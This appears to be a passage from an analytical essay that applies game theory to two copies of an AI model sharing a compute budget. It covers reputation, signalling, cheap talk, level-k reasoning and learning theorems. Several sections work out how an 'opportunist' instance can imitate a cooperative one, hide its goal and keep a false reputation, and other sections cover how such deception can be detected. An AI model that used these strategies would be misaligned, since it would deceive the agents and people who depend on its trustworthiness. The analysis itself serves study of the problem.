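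If p is above bⁿ⁻¹, a weak monopolist always fights. Because bⁿ⁻¹ shrinks quickly as n grows, this condition holds for most of a long game. Kreps and Wilson point out that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong monopolist keeps entrants out until about ten stages are left. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) that fighting early entrants can be rational even when each fight costs more than it directly earns.

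This suggests that A should give little weight to good behaviour early in the night if B knows when the night ends and wants A's trust until then. With p = 0.3 and b = 1/2, a weak monopolist always imitates a strong one while three or more entrants remain, so the entrants learn nothing from seeing it fight. In the earlier calculations, by contrast, every fair round multiplied the odds of a sharer by 1.29, no matter when it happened.

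Kreps and Wilson also show that the equilibrium can depend on beliefs about actions that nobody takes. Suppose there are two entrants, b is 1/2, and the monopolist is strong with probability 2/3. In one equilibrium, even a strong monopolist gives way to the first entrant, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness and lower its estimate of the probability that the monopolist is strong to 1/4. Since nobody fights the first entrant, Bayes' rule doesn't contradict this odd belief. Kreps and Wilson exclude it by requiring that a fight never make the monopolist seem weaker, which leaves the play described above as essentially the only equilibrium. Two copies of a model may have an advantage here, since they are likely to interpret an unexpected action the same way.

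### How much an informed player should give away

The opportunists and A had some interests in common, because both did well when B kept to its share in round one and because the players could also gain from a loan to a sharer. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed a more general theory of how much to reveal when one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains it with small examples.

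One of these examples fits a contest over servers. One of two servers is fast all night, and only B knows which. In every round, B picks a server to use and A blocks one of the two. A sees which server B picks but never learns whether B's job ran quickly. B's payoffs, which are A's losses, are as follows.

| | A leaves server 1 open | A leaves server 2 open |
|---|---|---|
| **B uses server 1** | 1 if server 1 is fast, otherwise 0 | 0 |
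| **B uses server 2** | 0 | 1 if server 2 is fast, otherwise 0 |

In matrix form, the game is diag(1,0) if server 1 is fast and diag(0,1) if server 2 is.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely. If B always uses the fast server, it earns 1/2 on average in round one. A then knows which server is fast and blocks it for the rest of the night, so B earns nothing more. B can do better by ignoring what it knows. Let p be the probability A assigns to server 1 being fast, and let B use server 1 with probability x whichever server is fast. B earns xp on average if A leaves server 1 open and (1 − x)(1 − p) if A leaves server 2 open. Setting x = 1 − p makes these equal, and B earns p(1 − p) per round whatever A does. At p = 1/2 this is 1/4 per round, so over ten rounds B earns 2.5, compared with 0.5 for always using the fast server.

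In the long run, no strategy does better than this. If B reveals some information, A's belief may rise or fall, but its average stays at p. For example, if p is 1/2, B could act so that A's belief ends up at 1/4 half the time and at 3/4 the other half. B would then earn 3/16 per round in both cases, which is less than the 1/4 it earns by revealing nothing. Spreading out A's beliefs always lowers B's average earnings because p(1 − p) is a concave function, meaning that its curve lies above any straight line between two of its points.

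The general rule also covers other payoffs. Let u(p) be what the informed player can guarantee per round by ignoring its information when the other player's belief is p. The long-run value of the game is cav u(p), the concavification of u, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. The informed player can reach this value because it can randomize its actions to lead the other player to any set of beliefs that average to p. It can't exceed the value because the other player's beliefs can't keep changing forever. Over 100 rounds, starting from 1/2, A's probability for server 1 can change by at most 0.05 per round on average. Once it has almost stopped changing, B's actions reveal almost nothing, and B earns about u at A's current belief.

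If u is concave, the informed player should reveal nothing. Suppose instead that B, the informed player, loses 1 whenever it uses the slow server and A has left that server open, and that every other outcome has a payoff of 0. Then u(p) is −p(1 − p), which is convex, and B may as well reveal everything because it avoids all losses by openly using the fast server.

In another of Renault's examples, the informed player does best by revealing only part of its secret. Here u is 0 at beliefs of 0, 1/2 and 1, but 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4. Starting from 1/2, the informed player earns nothing if it hides its secret or reveals it fully. But it can choose one action at the start and repeat it forever, picking the first action with probability 3/4 in one state and 1/4 in the other. This moves the other player's belief to 3/4 or 1/4, and the informed player earns 1 per round.

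Aumann and Maschler assumed that players care about their average payoff over a very long game. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) show that, for a wider class of long-run payoffs, the informed player can still guarantee the concavification, but the uninformed player may not be able to prevent the informed player from getting more.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) applies the same method to persuasion, and its main example has the same numbers as the reputation game. A prosecutor wants convictions, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

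Opportunists and sharers get a loan in only 30% of games, half as often as the prosecutor gets a conviction. The prosecutor has to choose the investigation in advance and report the result honestly, while an opportunist already knows its type when it acts. If A lent after every fair first round, opportunists would imitate every time instead of 3/7 of the time. An instance can't bind itself to a fixed rate of imitation, but training might have a similar effect because it fixes the policy π before any user arrives.

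### Why a false reputation wears out

In Kreps and Wilson's model, an imitator can keep its reputation until near the end, but a reputation is harder to keep when others see its actions only through noise. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a player that stays in the game indefinitely and faces a series of opponents who each play once. The player is either a committed type, which always behaves in the same way, or a normal type, which maximises its own payoff but values later rounds less than earlier ones. They proved that if the player is normal, the probability that its opponents give to the committed type falls to zero in every Nash equilibrium. The theorem has four main conditions:

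- Opponents see a public signal of what the player did, and every signal is possible after every action.
- With enough signals, opponents could work out from their frequencies which action the player had been taking.
- Opponents have exactly one best response to the committed type's behaviour.
- The committed type's behaviour is not the best choice for a normal player against that response.

The reputation cannot last indefinitely. If it did, opponents would be unable to tell the two types apart, so they would have to expect the normal type to behave like the committed one. A single bad signal would then hardly change their minds, since it could easily be noise. The normal player could therefore cheat occasionally with almost no damage to its reputation, and it would. But many small deviations would change the frequency of bad signals, so opponents would eventually be able to tell the types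 apart after all.

This argument fails if opponents see every action perfectly and the committed type never varies its behaviour. A single deviation then exposes the player, and fear of the consequences can sustain a false reputation permanently. But Cripps and colleagues note that their theorem still applies with perfect observation if the committed type acts at random, as the sharers in the earlier section did when they took more in 10% of rounds. An opportunist among them can always hope that A will attribute one more overdraw to an ordinary bad night.

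The theorem covers only what happens eventually, which may be too late for A. If an opportunist takes more in 12% of rounds and a sharer does so in 10%, the divergence is about 0.002 nats per round. A would need around 1,400 rounds to move from even odds to 20 to 1 that its co-player is an opportunist. Cripps and colleagues also stress that a sufficiently patient player can still profit from its reputation early on, even though it will eventually lose that reputation.

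This is consistent with Aumann and Maschler's result that a player can benefit from secrecy indefinitely. Their informed player cares only about the long-run average, so a gain in one round doesn't matter to it. Any player that discounts the future will eventually accept a tiny change in others' beliefs in exchange for a small gain today.

*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same three economists, extends the result to relationships in which A and B meet repeatedly and B can't see what A believes. Reputations can last if there is always new uncertainty about the player, for instance because its type sometimes changes. Instances that start each night with new instructions would create this uncertainty. A bad record from last week might be a poor guide to tonight's instance, and an opportunist could start again without its old reputation.

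### Signals that cost something

In the reputation game, a fair first round failed to identify sharers because opportunists could gain by imitating them. An opportunist gave up a payoff of 2 by playing fair and could gain 4 in return. If it had needed to give up more than 4, no opportunist would have played fair, and a fair first round would have proved that a player was a sharer.

The textbook chapter *Signalling* illustrates this with an example in which employers can't see how able a worker is and education doesn't make workers more productive. If less able workers need more effort to get an education, able workers may be the only ones who find it worth getting, and employers can then treat it as a sign of ability.

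B could likewise show that its user has no deadline by leaving its jobs until after midnight. Suppose a loan from A raises B's payoff by 4, and waiting lowers it by 1 if the user has no deadline and by 6 if the user has one. B would then wait to get the loan only if its user had no deadline. If waiting with a deadline lowered B's payoff by only 3, B would wait in either case, and A would learn nothing about the deadline.

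A costly signal also works only if the other player treats it as a signal. The education model has another equilibrium, in which nobody gets an education and employers pay everyone 3.75, the average of what the two kinds of worker produce. Employers in this equilibrium would not expect an educated worker to produce more, so no worker has a reason to get an education. Similarly, B won't wait until midnight if it expects A to see the delay as an accident of scheduling.

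### Messages that cost nothing

B could also tell A what its plan is. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the sender can say anything. Wolitzky notes that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the message is unrelated to the sender's type and the receiver ignores it. If the two players want the same thing, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are directly opposed, talk doesn't change what either of them gets.

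Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the case in between, where the sender can be only partly precise. Suppose B needs some fraction θ of the spare budget, and A considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A wants to give B exactly what it needs, and loses (θ − g)² if it gives g. B wants 0.1 more than it needs, and loses (θ + 0.1 − g)². If A believed exact requests, every instance would ask for 0.1 too much, so exact requests can't be honest in equilibrium.

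A rough request can be honest. Suppose B says "a little" if it needs less than 0.3 and "a lot" otherwise. A does best by giving the middle of the range B indicates, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An instance that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. Instances that need less prefer to say "a little", and those that need more prefer "a lot". A's expected loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without any message.

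With a bias of 0.05 instead of 0.1, B could send three different messages in equilibrium, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it couldn't usefully say anything. B is also better off with the more informative messages, because an error by A hurts both users.

If a second instance, C, knew the same facts as B, A could ask both and respond to any disagreement in a way neither would like. In Wolitzky's lecture, this can be enough to get honest answers from two senders who would each lie if asked alone. The method is less reliable when B and C are copies, since two copies with the same reason to lie may well come up with the same lie.

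B might instead be able to show A its instructions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie, and considers the cases in between, where lying is possible but costly. With verifiable disclosure, A can also learn from a refusal. If every sharer shows its instructions, an instance that refuses must be an opportunist, unless it has another reason to refuse, such as its user's privacy. A model trained to be honest may have something like a lying cost, in which case A could trust B's messages more than cheap-talk theory would allow.

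### Actions that are easy or hard to read

B can also reveal its goal by how it acts. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three properties of behaviour that researchers often confuse. Behaviour is legible if it narrows down the agent's possible goals. It is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and predictable if such an observer can tell what the agent will do next.

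In one of their illustrations, an agent crosses a grid towards one of three possible goals. A legible route makes the goal clear from the first step, while another route keeps all three goals possible for a while. In another, the agent takes a detour because its arm might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, but can predict the rest of it once it has begun. Behaviour can also be explicable but unpredictable if there are several equally good ways to reach the goal.

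If B needs extra computing time for three rounds and intends to be fair afterward, it could take the extra time in one block and then drop below its share in round four. An opportunist would have little reason to do that, so the pattern makes B's plan legible, although B gives up some of its budget. An opportunist that wanted to hide its plan would spread its overdraws over the night, overdrawing only as often as a typical sharer does. Chakraborti and colleagues treat hiding a goal as the reverse of revealing one, since both require a model of what the observer will infer.

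### Whether a shared model helps the reader or the imitator

Because B runs the same policy as A, it can estimate what A will infer from each action and what a sharer would do. B is therefore less likely than an agent with a different policy to misjudge how sharers behave and so reveal that it isn't one.

Such slips matter a lot in the two-round game. If A could recognise more than half of imitators after round one and refuse them loans, an opportunist would earn less by imitating than the 5 it gets by taking more at once. No opportunist would then imitate, and A could lend safely to every sharer, worth 0.3 per game to its user, whereas A gets nothing from lending if the imitation is perfect.

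A also gains from the shared model, because it can work out what it would do as an opportunist. If A took a fair first round as proof of a sharer, every opportunist would imitate and A would lend to all of them, losing an average of 0.4 per game. A avoids this loss by knowing how opportunists think. But A can't do better than break even on loans, because the equilibrium already assumes that A knows exactly how often opportunists imitate, and A still lacks B's private context.

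Sharing a model may help A more against deception that depends on one player thinking further ahead than the other. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulated a game in which a sender offered to split some money in each of 12 rounds and a receiver accepted or rejected each offer. The receiver used Bayes' rule to judge whether the sender was making random offers or trying to keep as much as it could. A sender that could simulate this reasoning began with a generous offer, which convinced the receiver that its offers were random, and then cut them sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers weren't evidence against randomness. The sender kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected.

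Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a way to notice when offers didn't match its expectations, even if it couldn't explain why, and to respond defensively, for example by refusing to continue. This led to fairer outcomes. Copies of one model start with the same ability to reason about each other, so neither has a built-in advantage like this sender's. But B may think about A for longer than A thinks about B, especially if only B's instructions mention deception.

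Poor self-knowledge also limits how well a copy can imitate another plan. An opportunist imitating a sharer might rely on the kind of flattering self-prediction that Blandfort and Pawar found, and take more in only 2% of rounds when real sharers do so in 10%. If A had records of how sharers behave, it could become suspicious of a co-player that took more too rarely, though it would need a long record of that co-player's moves to tell the difference.

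When B has something to hide, the shared model probably helps B more in short games, where A has few chances to spot a mistake and a good imitation needs only one or two convincing moves. The shared model helps both players when B wants A to understand it, because B can choose the action that it would find easiest to interpret in A's place.

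## When both instances model each other

In the reputation game, B chose its actions with A's conclusions in mind, but A had no secrets. When both instances have private plans, both reason this way. A's best action then depends on what B thinks A is planning, which depends on what B thinks A has concluded about B, and so on.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists call this series a belief hierarchy. In the earlier example of two researchers with related deadlines, A's first-order belief is that if A's own user has a deadline, B's user has one with probability 0.75.

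B's belief about A depends on B's own user. If B's user has a deadline, B assigns a probability of 0.75 to A's user having one, and otherwise 0.17. A doesn't know whether B's user has a deadline, so it has a second-order belief that B's figure is 0.75 with probability 0.75 and 0.17 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.60. One level up, A's estimate of what B thinks A believes about B's user averages 0.52. At higher levels, the averages keep falling towards 0.4, the probability of a deadline before anyone has read any instructions.

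One distribution over types generates every level of the instances' beliefs about each other's beliefs, which is how Harsanyi avoided an infinite regress. This works only if both instances know the distribution and each knows that the other knows it.

An interactive POMDP is a planning method that uses a few levels of the hierarchy. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models an agent that can't see the whole state of the world, so the agent gives each possible state a probability and updates these probabilities as it acts. In the interactive version, the state includes the other agent's beliefs.

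Suppose B keeps to its share as long as it thinks A is more likely to be a sharer than an opportunist, and otherwise takes more, with a 5% chance of a slip. As before, sharers take more in 10% of rounds and opportunists in 30%. A thinks B is equally likely to be trusting, with a prior of 0.9 that A is a sharer, or wary, with a prior of 2/3. In round one, B keeps to its share but one of A's jobs runs over, so A takes more. A then reasons as follows:

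1. An overdraw divides the odds that A is a sharer by three. A trusting B now gives this a probability of 0.75, and a wary B gives it 0.40.
2. In round two, a trusting B will therefore take more with probability 0.05 and a wary B with probability 0.95.
3. B does take more in round two, so the probability that B is wary rises from 0.5 to 0.95.
4. A kept to its share in round two, which raises a wary B's probability to 0.46. This is still below one half, so B will probably take more again in round three.
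5. If A keeps to its share in round three as well, a wary B's probability reaches 0.52, and B should go back to its share in round four.

If A compared only sharers with opportunists, B's two overdraws would multiply the odds that B is an opportunist by nine. By also tracking B's beliefs, A can see that B is retaliating and that one more fair round should be enough to end the retaliation.

In this example, B treats A's plan as fixed, so A has to reason only one level deep. If B also tracked A's beliefs about B, A would need a set of candidate beliefs at each level. With ten candidates per level, three levels would give 1,000 combinations, so planners usually stop at a fixed depth.

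### Inferring what each player believes about the other's goal

An outside observer may need to infer these beliefs from actions alone. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) simulates two drivers who want the same lane, each with a mistaken estimate of which lane the other wants. Large mistakes often led to a deadlock, with neither driver changing lanes. An observer who assumed that the drivers knew each other's goals would conclude that both wanted to stay in their current lanes, and so mispredict their next moves.

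Khan and colleagues instead give each agent its own version of the game, which contains the agent's real goal and its guess at the other agent's goal. The agent works out an equilibrium of that version and plays its part in it. The observer then searches for the goals and guesses that best reproduce the observed movements.

The search can settle on a wrong explanation, because several combinations of goals and guesses may each fit better than any similar combination. In the lane-change test, its first estimate was that each car believed the other was heading for the middle of the road, which would explain the deadlock but was false. Once one car began to change lanes, the method quickly found that car's actual belief. For the other car, it identified the kind of mistake but not its exact size, because the cars had separated by then and the belief no longer affected how that car drove.

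The same confusion could arise over the shared budget. Suppose A and B would each keep to their shares if they expected the same in return, but each puts the chance of that at 3%. This is below the 1/17 that would make restraint worthwhile, so both take more all night and each user gets 10 instead of 30. An observer who assumed that the instances understood each other would wrongly conclude that neither was willing to cooperate. A has an easier task than an outside observer because it knows its own goal and has to infer only what B wants and what B thinks A wants.

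### Thinking a fixed number of steps ahead

Level-k models end the regress more simply. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule and doesn't consider the other players. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on.

In a single round of the shared budget, every selfish player from level 1 upwards takes more than its share. The levels behave differently if the game lasts ten rounds and both instances know it. A level-0 instance might keep to its share until the co-player takes more, and then take more in every later round. A level-1 instance's best response is to keep to its share for nine rounds and take more in round ten, when the co-player can no longer retaliate. A level-2 instance expects this and takes more from round nine.

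| Level | First round in which it takes more | Total it expects for its user | Total if the co-player has the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 28 |
| 2 | 9 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 10 |

When two instances of the same level meet, each user gets 4 less than their instance expected. Every level-k player assumes that the co-player thinks exactly one step less than it does. Two players can't both be right about this, and the assumption is especially implausible when the co-player is a copy.

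A can work out B's level from B's actions only if different levels act differently. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that in many standard games they don't. In one negotiation over a pool of items, a level-0 player claims some of the items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player makes the same claim as the level-0 player, so A couldn't tell levels 0 and 2 apart. The levels do act differently in the ten-round budget, but A learns B's level only when B first takes more, which is too late for A to act first.

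Zhang and Sarkar built or adapted four games in which each level of reasoning they tested has a different correct action. In one game, five players in a ring choose numbers, and the correct choices for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't find them by repeatedly subtracting the same number. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. When told the opponent's level, the models reasoned accurately up to depth ten. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating a best response.

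When the models instead had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past actions, their accuracy fell sharply, by an amount that varied between games. A faces this harder task, usually with far fewer than 30 actions to go on. The models did considerably better when they explicitly considered the opponent's thinking in their written reasoning.

A model may also fail to change its depth of reasoning as a game goes on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot, people contribute less as the rounds go by. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round when they knew it was the last. Teo concludes that a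 model retrieves a level of reasoning that suits the general kind of game, with the depth set by its size, and keeps to it.

If this holds for A and B, they have the same depth and neither will adjust it during the night, so records of how copies have played would be a good guide to B. But Teo's paper is a working draft about one older family of models. The newer models in Zhang and Sarkar's study changed their depth correctly when told whom they faced, and Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models that did defect in the last round. A fixed depth may describe what a model does without prompting better than what it can do.

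### Why knowing the weights is not enough

It may be common knowledge between A and B that they run the same policy π, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through every level. Their private contexts are not common knowledge, and may not become so even if A and B exchange messages about them. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much a lack of common knowledge can matter.

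In a version of his example adapted to the shared budget, a dataset that A and B could process together is ready on half of all nights, and only A can see whether it is. If both start the joint job on such a night, each user gains 2, but if only one instance starts it, that instance's user loses 3. On other nights, starting the job always loses 3. When the dataset is ready, A's machine automatically tells B's. B's machine confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 0.1 probability of getting lost.

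If it were common knowledge that the dataset was ready, both instances could start the job and gain 2. With the messages, neither ever starts it:

1. If B receives nothing, the probability that the dataset is ready is only 0.05/0.55 = 0.09, so B doesn't start.
2. If A knows that the dataset is ready but gets no confirmation, either its message or B's reply was lost. The probability that A's message was lost is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53. In that case B has received nothing and won't start, so starting would earn A at most 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 3 = −0.63.
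3. If B receives one message but no answer to its confirmation, the confirmation was lost with probability 0.53. A is then in the position described in step 2 and won't start, so B doesn't start either.

The same argument applies however many messages the instances exchange. After 20 messages, both know that the dataset is ready, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. But the instance waiting for a reply still thinks it slightly more likely that its own last message was lost than that the reply was. A more reliable network wouldn't help, because when no reply arrives, the probability that the last message was lost is above one half however rarely messages get lost.

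The shared weights don't help either, because A can predict exactly what B would do after any number of messages but doesn't know how many B has received.

The confirmations cause the problem. If A's machine sent one message and B's couldn't reply, A could start the job whenever the dataset was ready, and B could start it whenever the message arrived. A would expect to gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and B would be certain that A was starting too.

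The result also depends on unlimited depth of reasoning. Suppose a level-0 instance starts the job whenever it knows that the dataset is ready. An instance at any higher level will then also start it once enough messages have arrived, though higher levels generally need more messages. Two copies that reason only a few steps could therefore do better than two that reason without limit.

### Putting the co-player's best response on the list

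A's predictions are guaranteed to become correct only if B's plan is on A's list. When B is also reasoning about A, B's plan is a best response to B's own list, so each instance's list must include the other's best response.

In the ten-round game, suppose A's list has only the level-0 plan, in which B never takes more first. A's best response is to take more from round ten. But B may reason the same way, so A adds "take more from round ten" to its list and gives it probability w. Taking more from round ten is now worth 32(1 − w) + 28w = 32 − 4w to A's user. Taking more from round nine is worth 30 against either plan, so it becomes A's best response if w is above 1/2.

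Now suppose B has the same list and the same w. If w is 0.4, both instances take more from round ten. That plan is on both lists, so each can learn what the other is doing. If w is 0.6, both take more from round nine, a plan on neither list, so each sees the other do something it had given zero probability. They could add this plan to their lists too, but their best response might then move to round eight, depending on the weights.

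The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave an example without this problem in 1993. They considered a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated forever and listed every plan that keeps to one's share until round t, or until the other player takes more, and then takes more from then on. They also listed the plan that never takes more first. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the other player's using each of these plans, it has a best response that is on the list.

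*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) sets out Kalai and Lehrer's general theorem on infinitely repeated games in which the players see each other's actions and each plays a best response to its own beliefs. The theorem requires those beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give a nonzero probability to anything that can really happen. For any margin ε, however small, play will then eventually be close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

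The players don't need to know each other's goals for this, and the outcome doesn't have to be good. If A and B each start out nearly certain that the other will always take more, they may both take more forever, which is also an equilibrium. The theorem also puts no limit on how long this takes, so it doesn't guarantee any result within a single night.

### What Nachbar, Foster and Young ruled out

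John Nachbar showed in 1997 that a grain of truth is hard to combine with other reasonable requirements. As Wyeth and colleagues present this result and a later extension, no set of strategies can have all four of these properties in certain games:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
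- Each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

The result applies to games where no action is always at least as good as the others, and a player does worse by committing to a known action than by responding to the other player. For example, B picks one of two fast servers to use, and A blocks one of them. B gets 1 if its server is open, and A gets 1 if it isn't. An instance whose choice is known in advance gets 0, whereas one that knows how its opponent randomises can always get at least 1/2 on average.

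If both instances in this game use deterministic plans, they can't both predict each other correctly and respond as well as possible, because B would have to choose the open server while A blocked the server B chose. They can both do so only if each randomises equally between the servers.

Nachbar's result therefore rules out a combination of properties in one class of games, but not learning in general. It doesn't cover the shared budget, where taking more is the better action in any single round. Kalai and Lehrer's list of plans is for a game like the shared budget, so the two results don't contradict each other.

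Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. In the server game, a perfectly rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and the random amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero. The players therefore don't randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. With probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor reach an equilibrium.

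This rules out mutual prediction between exact maximisers in games that require randomising, except for a negligible set of payoffs. The argument doesn't cover players that accept an almost-best action, since they can still randomise when two actions have nearly equal values.

### Sampling a plan instead of using the exact best response

Kang avoids these obstacles partly by excluding the games that cause them. Kang compares two payoffs for each player. The first is what the player gets by committing to a known action when the others respond in their own interest. The second is the lowest payoff the others could hold the player to if it knew how they were randomising. The theorem excludes games in which the first payoff is lower than the second for every player. This rules out the server game, where the payoffs are 0 and 1/2 for both instances, but not the shared budget, where both payoffs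 are 1.

Following a 2022 paper by Thomas Norman, Kang also requires correct predictions only for the play that actually occurs, so A doesn't have to know how B would have responded to an overdraw that A never makes.

Each player in Kang's model has a finite list of possible plans that includes the co-player's real one, samples a plan from its posterior, and responds to it. Over time, the posterior must concentrate on plans that leave the player with the same decision as the real plan does. If the players also carry out the responses they select, play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game.

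Kang also considers agents that predict only the co-player's next action and choose the best reply to it. Such agents eventually reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. With the shared budget, both instances take more in every round, because taking more is the best reply to any predicted action.

Kang then tested three ways of choosing actions with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B. In the first, the model answered directly with its reasoning mode switched off. In the second, it predicted the co-player's next action and then chose its own. In the third, it picked a likely plan for the co-player from a list, and a separate procedure simulated several responses to that plan and chose the best.

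The copies played five games. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. The other three were about shop promotions, helping someone who may stop making an effort, and selling goods of uncertain quality. Each game ran 20 times, for at least 200 rounds each time, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The first score counted any action that fitted a one-round equilibrium or the game's cooperative plan. The second counted only actions that fitted the cooperative plan, which the prompt described and told each copy to expect from the other. The table gives the range of each score across the games.

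| Payoffs | What counts | Answer directly | Predict the next action | Sample a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any equilibrium | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Known | The cooperative plan | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Learned from noisy results | Any equilibrium | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Learned from noisy results | The cooperative plan | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The 0% in the first row comes from the game about goods of uncertain quality. The direct method scored 100% in the other four games. The "any equilibrium" score is easy to achieve because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count.

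The third method scored much higher on cooperation, but this is little evidence of whether A could discover B's plan. The list included the cooperative plan, each copy was prompted to expect it, and both copies were supposed to follow it. Kang describes the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out such a plan once they have favourable beliefs about each other. The simulated responses also came from a procedure added to the model, so a copy that only reasons before acting might do worse.

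### Oracles that settle circular questions

Reflective oracles avoid the regress without excluding games such as the server game. If A tries to predict B's action by running B's program, and B's program runs A's, the simulation never ends. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that either program can consult instead. It answers questions of the form "given this history, will this program choose this action with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

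In the server game, A could ask whether B will use server 1 with a probability above 1/2, and block server 1 if the answer is yes. B could ask whether A will block server 1 with a probability above 1/2, and use server 2 if the answer is yes. If the oracle always answered yes to A, A would always block server 1 and B would always use server 2, so the answer to A would be wrong. Always answering no would fail in the same way. The oracle's answers are consistent only if it answers each question at random with equal probabilities, so that both instances choose each server half the time.

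Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended this work. Their set contains every strategy an ordinary program can compute and a best response to every reasonable prior over the set. They prove that players whose beliefs cover the whole set meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game.

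Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the set because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart. One of them goes through a list of all programs and, in round t, tends to do the opposite of what program t would do, so no deterministic strategy in the set can match it in every round. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set can't represent arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

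Wyeth and colleagues also cover players that don't know the rules of the game or that other players exist. Each player samples a possible environment from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then samples again. In any computable game, the probability that each player is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

No one could use a reflective oracle exactly. Some are limit-computable, so a program can approximate their answers more and more closely but can never tell how close it has come. The players also need to share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, although they speculate that it might suit members of one culture. Copies of one model may fit it better, since they are likely to settle a circular question in similar ways. But their contexts differ, and nobody has shown that a language model's guesses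 about its copies are consistent in the way the theorems require.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict themselves. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its surroundings, including other agents, but treats its own choices as separate. The paper's agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions and observations. An agent's own behaviour can then be evidence about other agents, such as those built from the same base model.

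If these beliefs contain a grain of truth, each agent's predictions become correct even while the others are still learning. Meulemans and colleagues prove that play then approaches a state in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are correlated with the others'.

Their most general agents start with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. Two copies of one program take less space to describe than two unrelated programs, so the agents expect to meet others like themselves. If A reasoned this way, it would be right about B's weights. But one set of instructions also takes less space to describe than two, so the same prior would make A too ready to believe that B has A's instructions, until B's actions showed otherwise.

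## Treating one's own choice as evidence about a copy

When both instances know that the game lasts ten rounds, cooperation tends to break down from the last round backwards, because neither can retaliate after round ten. But A could treat its own choice in round ten as evidence about B's, since B has the same weights, faces the same payoffs and is considering the same question at the same time. B has probably made the same choice as A, so each user probably gets 3 if A keeps to its share and 1 if A takes more. Even a selfish A might therefore keep to its share in round ten, although B can no longer react to that choice.

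The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in the 1980s. A treats a decision it is still making as evidence about B. This goes further than using its own plan as a sample of the population, because A knows its plan before it decides anything.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Let p be the probability that B keeps to its share if A does, and q the probability that B keeps to its share if A takes more. A's user can expect 3p if A keeps to its share and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q if A takes more. By this calculation, A should keep to its share if 3p is greater than 1 + 4q.

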